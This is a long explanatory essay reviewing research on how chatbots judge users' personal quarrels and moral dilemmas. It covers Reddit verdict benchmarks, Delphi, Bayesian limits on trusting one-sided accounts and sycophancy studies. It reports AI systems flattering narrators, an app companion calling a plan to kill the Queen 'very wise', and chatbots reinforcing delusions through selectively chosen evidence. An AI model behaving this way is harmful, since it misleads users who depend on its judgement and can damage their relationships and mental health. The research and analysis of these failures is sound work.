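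The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because the researchers didn't vary what raters rewarded. In the paper's long games, "normative" means what raters approve of, but in its one-off games it means the Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only her own choice. Post-trained models' predictions were closer to this equilibrium than base models' were. But in a one-off game of cooperating or defecting, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which raters who like cooperation would be unlikely to reward. The paper also suggests that post-trained models are familiar with textbook games, which seems a better explanation for this part of the result. None of the games concerned everyday norms, for which post-trained models estimate average approval very well.

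### A forum that hands out verdicts

Researchers who compare models' verdicts with people's often use r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum with 24 million members, according to Nautilus. Someone describes a quarrel, and commenters either say who is in the wrong (the narrator, the other party, both or neither) or ask for more information. The comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) decides the official verdict.

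The forum's users aren't a representative sample of the public, because they choose to join and choose which disputes to judge. In a survey of them that Vice reported, 63% were female and just under 70% had never been married, although women may be more likely to complete surveys. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* warns that Reddit users may not be representative, and checks its findings by collecting dilemmas from a census-matched sample of 510 Americans. Votes also influence later votes, which skews the totals towards the leading verdict, so Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) counted comments instead in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. The official verdict is therefore some evidence of what the forum's users approve of, but weak evidence of what a country's people approve of.

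Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 forum posts to seven models that are now old. The forum had blamed only the other party in 76.4% of the posts, so a program that always did the same would agree with it about three times in four. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 came closest to the forum, with an alpha of only 0.34. When a woman asked whether she was wrong to refuse to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister, the seven models gave four different verdicts. The models were more informative together, since the more of them cleared a narrator, the more commenters tended to do so too. Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *SocialGaze*, instead improved GPT-3.5's agreement with human consensus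 by having it describe a situation from several perspectives before judging.

A single verdict doesn't show how divided people are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of commenters who found the narrator's behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did, across 1,618 dilemmas. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of different models by 22. The models did well where nearly all commenters agreed. Where commenters split evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 points, which is the same error as answering "acceptable" 84% of the time when half the commenters did. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values.

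But most of these tests compare a model's own verdict with the crowd's. A model that could correctly report that a crowd was evenly split could still give the same verdict every time, just as a judge might stand by her ruling while knowing that the public disagrees. A model can therefore have low agreement with the crowd even if it can report the crowd's opinion accurately, and high agreement doesn't show that its verdicts are good. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that most of the evaluations focus on matching human judgements, which may not reveal whether a model can reason morally.

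The form of the request also changes the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on newer posts from the forum. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as asking again did, but retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. On a sample balanced across types of verdict, models that had to choose a label blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the story, with no instructions, this fell to 9.2%, and many replies gave no verdict. These figures are rough because another model sorted the free replies into verdicts, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time. But the two people agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, and the drop is large. A model's score on such a test may be a poor guide to the advice an ordinary user gets,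 which may also suffer from sycophancy.

### The case for Delphi and the case against it

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a research model first presented in 2021. Its developers trained it to give moral judgements using 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Its answer to "killing a bear" is "it's wrong", and it also rates killing a bear to please a child as unacceptable, but it rates killing a bear to save a child as acceptable. On new examples from the same collection, its answers matched the annotators' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had not been trained on that collection.

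Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from a crowd instead of from principles. The first is that principles conflict in ordinary situations, such as lying to protect a relative's feelings, and AI systems have trouble applying them. The second is that researchers who choose the principles impose their own values, which they can do less by starting from many people's judgements of simple cases. The philosopher John Rawls similarly proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases.

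The main critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), argues that Delphi can't be purely descriptive, because a system that answers a new question with "you shouldn't" is telling people what to do. Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox, which anyone can check, but moral questions have no such check, and the average view is often the majority's. Talat and colleagues point to anti-Roma prejudice, which most people in some parts of Europe share, and to the many Americans who once accepted slavery. They think that people form moral views through debate, and that users can't debate with Delphi or hold it to account.

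They are right that a majority can't make discrimination acceptable, but the argument is much weaker for manners. If nearly everyone in a social circle minds when guests leave early, then leaving early is rude there, and anyone who denied it would be wrong about that circle. Delphi's training data combined moral questions with questions about manners, because Jiang and colleagues accept research that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. The data also included health advice, such as not drinking soy milk if you have a soy allergy.

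Agreement with a crowd also reveals little about the principles behind an answer. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties, would both call killing four people worse than killing one, but they might disagree about whether killing one to save four is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They tested Delphi on some 8,000 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It disagreed with 1.3% overall, and with 6% of those about rich, poor or homeless people and similar groups. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall rate of disagreement to 0.2%. They conclude that Delphi has learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Some of the errors may also come from the wording, since "have the right" can describe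 how a society treats poor people or how it should treat them.

Rawls later held that principles must correct people's judgements as well as be corrected by them, and Jiang and colleagues built versions of Delphi with extra data on social justice or explicit moral rules. These versions made fewer errors of this kind, but someone had to choose the data and the rules, which brought back the influence of the researchers' own values. Learning from a crowd was supposed to minimise that influence. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

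### When to report and when to dissent

A chatbot that only reports what others think isn't neutral, because the report can change the user's own judgement. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 2,159 people judged dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, and some of them then saw what share of the forum's commenters agreed with them, but no arguments. Those people changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% for people who saw nothing about others' views. The figure was 27.3% for those who learned that they were in the minority. Chen and colleagues stress that nobody knows whether the revised judgements were any better. Telling a user that "most people would say you were wrong" can therefore have a strong influence, even when "most people" are the users of one forum.

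When a user asks what other people think, a chatbot should report their views accurately, whatever its own verdict, and say who those people are and how far they agree with each other. For example, a Roma family deciding where to live needs to know how common prejudice against Roma is in each town, and a chatbot that understated it out of disapproval would harm them.

If a user asks a chatbot what is right, the chatbot should give the majority's view a lot of weight on questions of manners. It should give that view much less weight where the majority has its facts wrong or the burden falls on someone else, and in those cases it has good reason to dissent. When opinion is evenly divided, the chatbot should say that there is no consensus before it takes a side.

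A serious argument against letting chatbots dissent from the majority at all is that one company's model may give the same verdict to millions of people, none of whom can hold it to account as they could a friend. But a chatbot that only reported majority views would add to the pressure that Chen and colleagues measured, and would have been little help to an opponent of slavery when most people accepted it. A safer course is for a chatbot to clearly separate its report of what people approve of from its own verdict.

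A chatbot could answer the question about the phone like this: "In a 2019 survey, 70% of American adults said this is rarely or never acceptable, though a third of those with partners admitted doing it. I think it's usually wrong, because your partner hasn't agreed to it." The user can check the first sentence against the survey and argue with the second, but she can't learn from either whether her own partner would mind.

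## What a model can know of a user's life from the user's account

Polls can show the user how many Americans mind having their messages read, but all the chatbot knows about her own partner is what she tells it. Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that this dependence on the user's account will be hard to remove, even from better chatbots. Most of the paper, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, is about delusions that people develop with chatbots, but this argument applies to anyone who asks a chatbot for advice about another person.

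### The inheritance in the vault

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chatbots are not in their users' everyday world. Claude, for example, doesn't know who Osler's mother is.
2. Much of daily life leaves no electronic record that a chatbot could consult.
3. Much of what people say about their lives is interpretation, not fact.
4. A chatbot therefore can't easily check what users tell it about themselves, so it builds its replies on their accounts.

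Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to get hold of a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude cannot know whether the inheritance exists, but it accepts that the family situation is difficult and suggests talking to her mother, looking into Swiss law and hiring a lawyer.

A lawyer might give a new client similar advice, and it would probably do little harm, since somebody would soon ask to see a will. But a good lawyer would first ask who had left the inheritance, because a living mother's savings don't yet belong to her daughter. A chatbot could ask that too. Its training text contains a lot about wills, banks and families, so it can often notice that a story is unlikely or contradicts itself, but it can't call the mother to check whether the story is true.

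The first two premises are only partly true and are becoming less so. Many couples now quarrel by text message, and some chatbots have a memory of earlier conversations or access to their users' accounts. The third premise will probably last longer. A recording of a family dinner could show that the sister said "You look tired", but not whether she meant it kindly, and the people at the table might disagree about that too.

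A chatbot has only the user's account to start from, but it doesn't have to accept the account as true. It can say "if your mother does have this money" and ask how the user knows. Osler doubts that companies will want to discourage conversations in which users talk about their lives, since these build the trust that brings people back. She also told Live Science, for *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, that users complained when OpenAI released a less sycophantic model in August 2025, and that the company then promised to make it warmer.

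Osler has since put her worry more strongly, saying in the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* that chatbots lack the experience and social embeddedness to know when to go along with people and when to push back. Researchers can test at least part of this claim about what chatbots can do.

### When to take someone's word

Philosophers have long asked when a hearer may believe a speaker without independent reasons. David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust testimony because experience has shown us that people usually tell the truth about matters of a given kind. On this view, the hearer needs some reason to think the speaker reliable. Thomas Reid answered in 1764 that people naturally tend to believe what they hear, and that children could learn very little otherwise. Modern philosophers who follow Reid think a hearer may believe a speaker if she has no reason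 to doubt him. Elizabeth Fricker, who is closer to Hume, thinks the hearer must also keep watching for signs that the speaker is insincere or mistaken.

This disagreement makes little difference for most of what users say. If a user writes that she had dinner with her sister on Sunday, a follower of Reid would believe her by default, and a follower of Hume would believe her because people rarely get such things wrong. If she writes that her sister was unfair, both have reason to be cautious, because she has a stake in the matter and can't observe her sister's motives.

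A chatbot is badly placed to watch the user as Fricker asks. In a typed conversation it can't see her face or hear her voice, though it can compare what she says now with what she said earlier. The user also risks very little by misleading it, whereas a friend may find out that she slanted the story and trust her less.

Omission is probably a bigger problem than lying. A misleading account of a quarrel can consist entirely of true statements. A user might say that her sister left dinner without saying goodbye, but omit that she herself had just made fun of her sister's job. A chatbot would then misjudge the quarrel even though everything it was told was true. Osler notes that people can do this without meaning to. By disclosing facts selectively, they get a chatbot to support a story in which they are the wronged partner in a break-up or the rational one in a family argument.

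People also explain their actions when they describe them. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their judgements as evidence accumulates, separates what a narrator did from the narrator's explanation of it. It uses the sociologists Scott and Lyman's distinction between excuses, such as "I didn't know she was that upset", and justifications, which accept responsibility but deny that the act was wrong. Such explanations may well be true, but people in the wrong offer them too, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

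### How far one story should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much less. Suppose that a quarrel is equally likely to have been the user's fault or her partner's. Suppose also that people blame their partner with probability 0.9 when the partner was at fault, and with probability 0.7 when they were at fault themselves. If the user blames her partner, the probability that he was at fault is

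(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56.

Her story raises the listener's estimate that the partner was at fault from 50% to only 56%. A model that treats her as a neutral witness assumes she would blame the partner with probability 0.9 if he was at fault and 0.1 if he wasn't. It calculates 0.45 / 0.50 and reaches 90%. The two estimates differ only because the listener and the model make different assumptions about how often people tell such stories when they are in the wrong.

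These numbers are only illustrative. If users always blame either their partner or themselves, they blame themselves with probability 0.3 when they were at fault and 0.1 when they weren't, so an admission raises the probability that the user was at fault from 50% to 75%. Admissions are better evidence than accusations because people make fewer of them without good reason. A chatbot that quickly reassures a user who thinks she behaved badly dismisses the most informative thing she is likely to tell it.

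A longer list of complaints, on the other hand, may add very little, because all of them come from one person with one motive. If she would have listed them whoever was at fault, the probability should stay at 56%. A model that counted ten complaints as ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the accusation above, would instead multiply the odds by 9/7 ten times and end up above 92%.

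Real stories contain details as well as blame. A user may mention in passing that she threw a plate, and details like this let commenters on r/AmItheAsshole blame a narrator after hearing only the narrator's side. Without such details, the sensible reply is that either person could have been at fault. Models seldom say so. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a small study of replies to ambiguous social situations, found that only 9 of 72 replies left the situation open. Another 29 settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. Some of these developed the user's own guess, while others replaced it with a different reading that was just as confident. These mistakes are not all flattery, because a model that tells a worried user her date surely meant well is contradicting her, with no more support than if it had told her he surely didn't.

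### What friends and therapists have to go on

Friends and therapists also hear only one side and can be misled, yet people still find them useful. Osler points out that friends and therapists influence the stories people tell about themselves through their questions and reactions, and that a couple can talk each other into a shared false memory.

But a friend usually knows the person telling the story. She may have heard the user admit fault after earlier quarrels, and so estimate that the user would blame her partner with probability only 0.3 if the user herself had been in the wrong. The same accusation then raises the friend's probability that the partner was at fault from 50% to 75%. If the friend knows that the user always blames her partner, the accusation leaves her estimate at 50%. A friend may also have watched the couple together or heard from somebody else who was there. She also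 has to live with the results of her advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, point out that a friend may weigh loyalty against the consequences for everyone else involved, whereas a language model is outside the social relationships that hold human confidants to account.

A therapist may never meet a client's partner, but she hears the client for months and can notice when a story changes. She also sees how the client treats her when she disagrees, which is first-hand evidence of how the client treats people. She rarely needs to decide who was right, and helping the client work out what to do next requires much less knowledge of the partner than judging him would.

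A chatbot with a long memory could also notice when a user's story changes, and it can see to some extent how the user takes disagreement. Unlike a friend, it can't observe the user's partner independently. It could most easily copy a therapist's restraint, since nothing forces it to judge someone it has never heard from.

### Clearing whoever is writing

Models have often sided with narrators even when the narrators' own accounts gave reason to object. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the narrator. On average, the models affirmed the narrator's actions in 51% of them. In one example reported by The Decoder, the narrator had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top comment explained that visitors are meant to take their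 rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the narrator's intention to clean up. The narrator had supplied all the relevant facts, so missing information does not excuse that reply.

*ELEPHANT*, a set of tests by a team that includes several of the same researchers, directly tests whether models side with whoever is writing. Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the narrator, had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view, and asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. In one case, a mother had told her daughter "you are young and stupid" during an argument about birth control, and the daughter later refused to help her. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them was telling the story.

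Cheng and colleagues count clearing both narrators as sycophancy, because a model with consistent values would take one side. But a listener who thinks after each version that the narrator is 56% likely to be in the right, and who has to answer in one word, will clear both and get the worst possible score without flattering anyone. Clearing both is also reasonable if neither was at fault. The test therefore can't distinguish flattery from ordinary reliance on the story, although the mother and daughter are both cleared in either case. A low score doesn't establish good judgement either, because a model that blamed every narrator would score zero.

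Other results from *ELEPHANT* suggest that flattery is only part of the problem. When models could reply freely, they accepted both narrators' framing of the conflict in 76% of cases. *ELEPHANT* also compared answers that people had preferred with ones they had rejected, using datasets of the kind companies train on. The preferred answers were more validating and less direct, but no more accepting of the user's framing. Human ratings may well teach models to be soothing, but the tendency to accept the user's framing seems to have another source. This fits Osler's argument but doesn't prove it.

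This tendency was also hard to remove. Training a small model to question the user's framing had little effect. Rewriting the stories in the third person reduced how often GPT-4o cleared both sides only from 40% to 35%. Asking it for two opposite perspectives did make it less accepting of the narrator's framing, but people in distress may not want a debate.

*FIGS* (2026) criticises *ELEPHANT*'s scoring of single replies for counting warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed that scoring, but most failed *FIGS*'s own measure of whether the validation was appropriate. *FIGS* considers the two-sided test more direct.

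Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the two-sided test on 1,000 of the conflicts with newer models. They tested both the programming interfaces that researchers normally use and the apps that most people use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts through its programming interface but only 43.0% in its app. For ChatGPT-5.3, the rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. Culture alone can't explain DeepSeek's difference, because the same company runs both versions, though Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may partly explain its app's more consistent verdicts. Instructions that companies add to their apps seem a likelier cause, although the study couldn't identify one. Most published figures come from programming interfaces, so they may be a poor guide to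 what apps tell ordinary users about their quarrels.

### A million conversations with Claude

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, began with a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000, and an automatic classifier picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

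A second automatic check assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships therefore made up about 12% of the total but a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). Often Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong, with only the user's word for it. In other cases it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

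Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks that pushback, combined with hearing only one side, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, but pushback can't explain much of the gap in sycophancy between domains. If it adds 9 points to the sycophancy rate everywhere, 6 points more pushback should add only about half a point (0.06 × 9), while the rate in relationship conversations was 16 points above the overall rate. Either pushback has a far stronger effect when people talk about relationships, or something else about those conversations matters more, and the partner's absence is an obvious candidate.

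Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a large amount of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships based on them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave.

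To test the result, the researchers took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They had the new models continue part of each conversation as if the earlier replies were their own. The test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have apparently already said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other domains. In one conversation, a user asked whether her texts seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when she objected. Opus 4.7 also considered the rest of her account. It replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that she had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

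The study has several limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Claude's users don't represent the public. The graders were Claude models and may have misjudged some conversations, although staff checked a small number by hand. Much else changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic can't say how much the new training contributed without an otherwise identical model that didn't receive it. Transcripts don't show what people did afterwards. The test used conversations that had already gone wrong, so the rate may not have halved in everyday use as it did there.

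Another limit would remain even with better grading, because the grader read the same one-sided account as Claude. It could judge whether Claude had claimed more than the account supported, but not whether the partner was really to blame. In the earlier example, training may bring a model down from 90% to about 56%, but it adds no information about whose fault the quarrel was.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

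Cheng and colleagues tested whether unwarranted agreement influences people in three experiments with Americans. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. In all four, the forum had blamed the narrator and GPT-4o had not. Some participants read a reply that took the narrator's side, and the others read one that followed the forum's verdict. On a seven-point scale, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right and about 1.4 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read the supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

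In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues used people's own quarrels. They accepted only people who remembered a quarrel very similar to one of four common kinds, such as leaving somebody out, which excluded more than half of the volunteers. The remaining 800 each discussed their quarrel for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. The differences were smaller than in the earlier experiment but in the same direction. People who talked to the supportive version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

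In the remaining experiment, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply affected their view of the quarrel about equally either way. A friend who always agreed might therefore do similar harm.

The live experiment is weaker evidence that chatbots mislead people than it first appears. It shows that people's judgements move towards the chatbot's, but neither version of GPT-4o had a way to determine who had been at fault, and each version's verdict was fixed before the conversation began. Some participants who received support may have been in the right, and some who received criticism may have planned to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The experiment also had no neutral version, so the results don't show how much of the difference came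 from support making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Participants reported only what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

In an exploratory result, the supportive replies mentioned the other person and her point of view less often. This suggests a modest remedy, which is for the chatbot to ask the user how her sister would describe the dinner. It can do this without knowing what the sister thinks. Staying silent about blame may not be enough, because when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement. A chatbot that has heard only one side may have to say so outright, or the user may think it has taken her side.

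## When a chatbot's agreement stands in for other people's

When a chatbot seems to take a user's side in a quarrel, she may feel that a second person has looked at it and seen what she saw. People depend on that feeling for far more than quarrels, including for checking their own senses. Osler describes hearing a ringing noise and asking her partner whether they hear it too. If they do, something nearby is ringing; if not, her tinnitus may be getting worse. She also imagines somebody denying that there is a mug in front of her, which would make her doubt either her own eyes or whether the two of them could understand each other at all.

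When someone hears a noise and their partner hears it too, the partner's agreement gives them intersubjective validation, the sense that something is real or right because another person sees it the same way. People also want this for interpretations. After an argument with a colleague, someone may ask a friend whether the colleague was rude, and a firm "no" can undermine even a fairly confident judgement. A chatbot's agreement can produce the same feeling, but it usually provides much less evidence.

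### What a second opinion adds

The partner's answer is evidence because it would probably have been different if there had been no noise. Suppose Osler thinks a real noise and tinnitus are equally likely, and her partner would say "yes" 95% of the time if the noise were real and 5% of the time if it were tinnitus. A "yes" then raises the probability of a real noise from 50% to 95%.

Now suppose she asks a chatbot what the ringing in her flat could be, and it suggests a smoke alarm or a faulty charger. The advice may be sensible, and it isn't flattery. But the chatbot assumed the ringing was real and would have given the same advice if she had imagined it, so the probability that it is real stays at 50%.

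Many cases fall in between, because a chatbot knows things the user didn't tell it. Suppose it judges a claim by its own knowledge in a fifth of its replies, and is right in 90% of those, but simply agrees with the user in the rest. It then agrees with a true claim with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.98, and with a false one with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.82. Its agreement raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only 54%. A user learns more from its disagreement, which lowers the probability to 10%, because it disagrees only when it has used its own knowledge.

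### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a metal mask and a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created with the app Replika. Writers on chatbots and delusion, including Osler, often cite his case, but the judge's account in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) complicates it.

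Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre by British troops at Amritsar. That spring he applied to several military and police forces, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Sarai therefore can't have given him the idea, and he had begun to act on it before Sarai existed.

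The chatbot did support him once he started using it. On 5 December, he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December, he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it replied that it did not think so. On 17 December, he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The prosecution told the court that the chatbot called this "very wise", according to The Journal, an Irish news site. When he asked on 22 December whether he could act earlier than planned, it reassured him. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except the chatbot.

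Yet Sarai may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, the chatbot replied that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered this in the castle grounds, and Hilliard accepted that explanation.

Of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence, two thought Chail had been psychotic, meaning he had lost contact with reality. The third thought Chail had known throughout that he was talking to a program, but that the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard decided that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, that his psychosis had begun no earlier than September, and that he had thought of killing the Queen before he fell ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

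The case shows that a chatbot can affirm a delusional plan and that a user may take its replies seriously. It can't show whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without those replies. It is also a poor guide to how current chatbots behave, since it happened almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A notebook that answers back

Osler explains such cases with the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend beyond a person's head into tools and other people. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address of a museum in his notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler imagines Otto relying instead on a chatbot that lists a nonexistent museum among his favourite places. Otto then has a false memory and may search Manhattan for the museum.

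In that example, the chatbot introduces the error, whereas Chail introduced his own errors and Sarai affirmed and elaborated on them. Osler calls either result a "distributed delusion", by which she means a false belief, memory or story about oneself that arises between a person and an AI system. She uses "delusion" loosely, so the person needn't be ill.

According to Osler, a chatbot can contribute to a distributed delusion both as a tool for thinking, which stores plans and helps develop them, and as an apparent companion, which seems to understand the user and share her world. Otto's notebook could store a false belief, but it could not express agreement with it. The chatbot's fluent, well-informed text gives the belief authority, and its friendly manner makes the belief feel shared. Osler thinks this can happen even when users know they aren't talking to a person.

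The evidence that companionship matters is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply changed people's view of a quarrel about as much when they thought an AI system had written it as when they thought a person had. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of general knowledge in which people's beliefs shifted more if they considered a chatbot intelligent, and considering it conscious mattered less. Authority may therefore do more than companionship to change people's minds about facts. But neither study tested lonely people, the group Osler worries about most, over several weeks.

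She also speculates that Sarai helped turn Chail's beliefs into action, because psychiatrists have long observed that people seldom act on their delusions. The dates in the court record are evidence against a strong version of this claim, since he already had the crossbow when he began talking to Sarai. Sarai could still have strengthened his resolve.

### How a perfect reasoner can spiral

A chatbot's repeated agreement can mislead users who are neither ill nor careless. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated user who always applies Bayes' rule correctly.

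The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and at first thinks it 50% likely. In each round, she says "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6, and replies with one piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot invents it. The user knows how reliable the evidence is but wrongly assumes that every reply is impartial.

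Each report therefore multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the answer it supports. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when she becomes 99% sure of the false answer. This takes twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one, since 1.5<sup>12</sup> is about 130 and 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1. If all replies are impartial, the chance that she ever gets there is (0.4/0.6)<sup>12</sup>, or 0.8%.

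Sycophancy makes her belief reinforce itself. Suppose that 80% of replies are sycophantic and her belief in the truth has fallen to 30%. The next report supports the truth with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, so her belief will probably fall further. If it had risen to 70%, the probability would be 0.68 and her belief would probably keep rising. Chance differences early in the conversation can therefore determine what she ends up believing, even though the chatbot isn't steering her toward a particular answer. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became almost certain of the false answer.

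One remedy is to make the chatbot report only real evidence. This made spirals rarer, but sycophancy still made them more common, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, because the chatbot can still choose which evidence to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a real item chosen at random would support her 40% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the two items supports her is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A chatbot that cites accurate sources can therefore mislead her by leaving others out.

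Another remedy is to warn the user. In the model, a warned user understands exactly how sycophantic replies work and estimates how common they are during the conversation. Warned users spiralled much less often. Moderate sycophancy was the most dangerous for them, because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easy to recognise. Combining the two remedies didn't eliminate spirals either. Real but selected evidence misled warned users more than invented evidence did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

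However, the remaining risk to a warned user is very small. If she starts out undecided and correctly understands how evidence reaches her, the chance that evidence will ever multiply the odds of the false answer by 99 is at most 1 in 99. Averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considers possible, she therefore spirals in at most about 1% of conversations, close to the rate with an impartial chatbot. A warning would nearly solve the problem if people reasoned like the simulated user.

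Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

The simulated user also never asks anyone else. In the ringing example, a single answer from the partner would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, a larger factor than seven of the chatbot's reports would produce together. The model therefore best describes people who have stopped consulting others. Torres, for example, cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

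### Nineteen people and 390,000 messages

Two studies from 2026 examine real users' chat logs from such episodes. They use nearly the same logs, from 19 people who reported harm. Many of these people came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and journalists referred some of the others. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

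Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, had a language model label each of 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsements. They then fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn. The statistical model included the influence of users and chatbots on each other and on their own later messages. It fitted the logs much less well without the chatbots' influence on users, which counts against the view that the chatbots merely echoed beliefs that would have developed anyway.

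Users had a strong effect on chatbots, but half of it faded within about half a turn. Chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and exceeded users' effect on chatbots after about two turns. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot produces each reply by continuing the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so one endorsement makes another more likely. A user who sees the chatbot agree twenty times may think it reconsidered the matter each time, when it was largely continuing its first answer.

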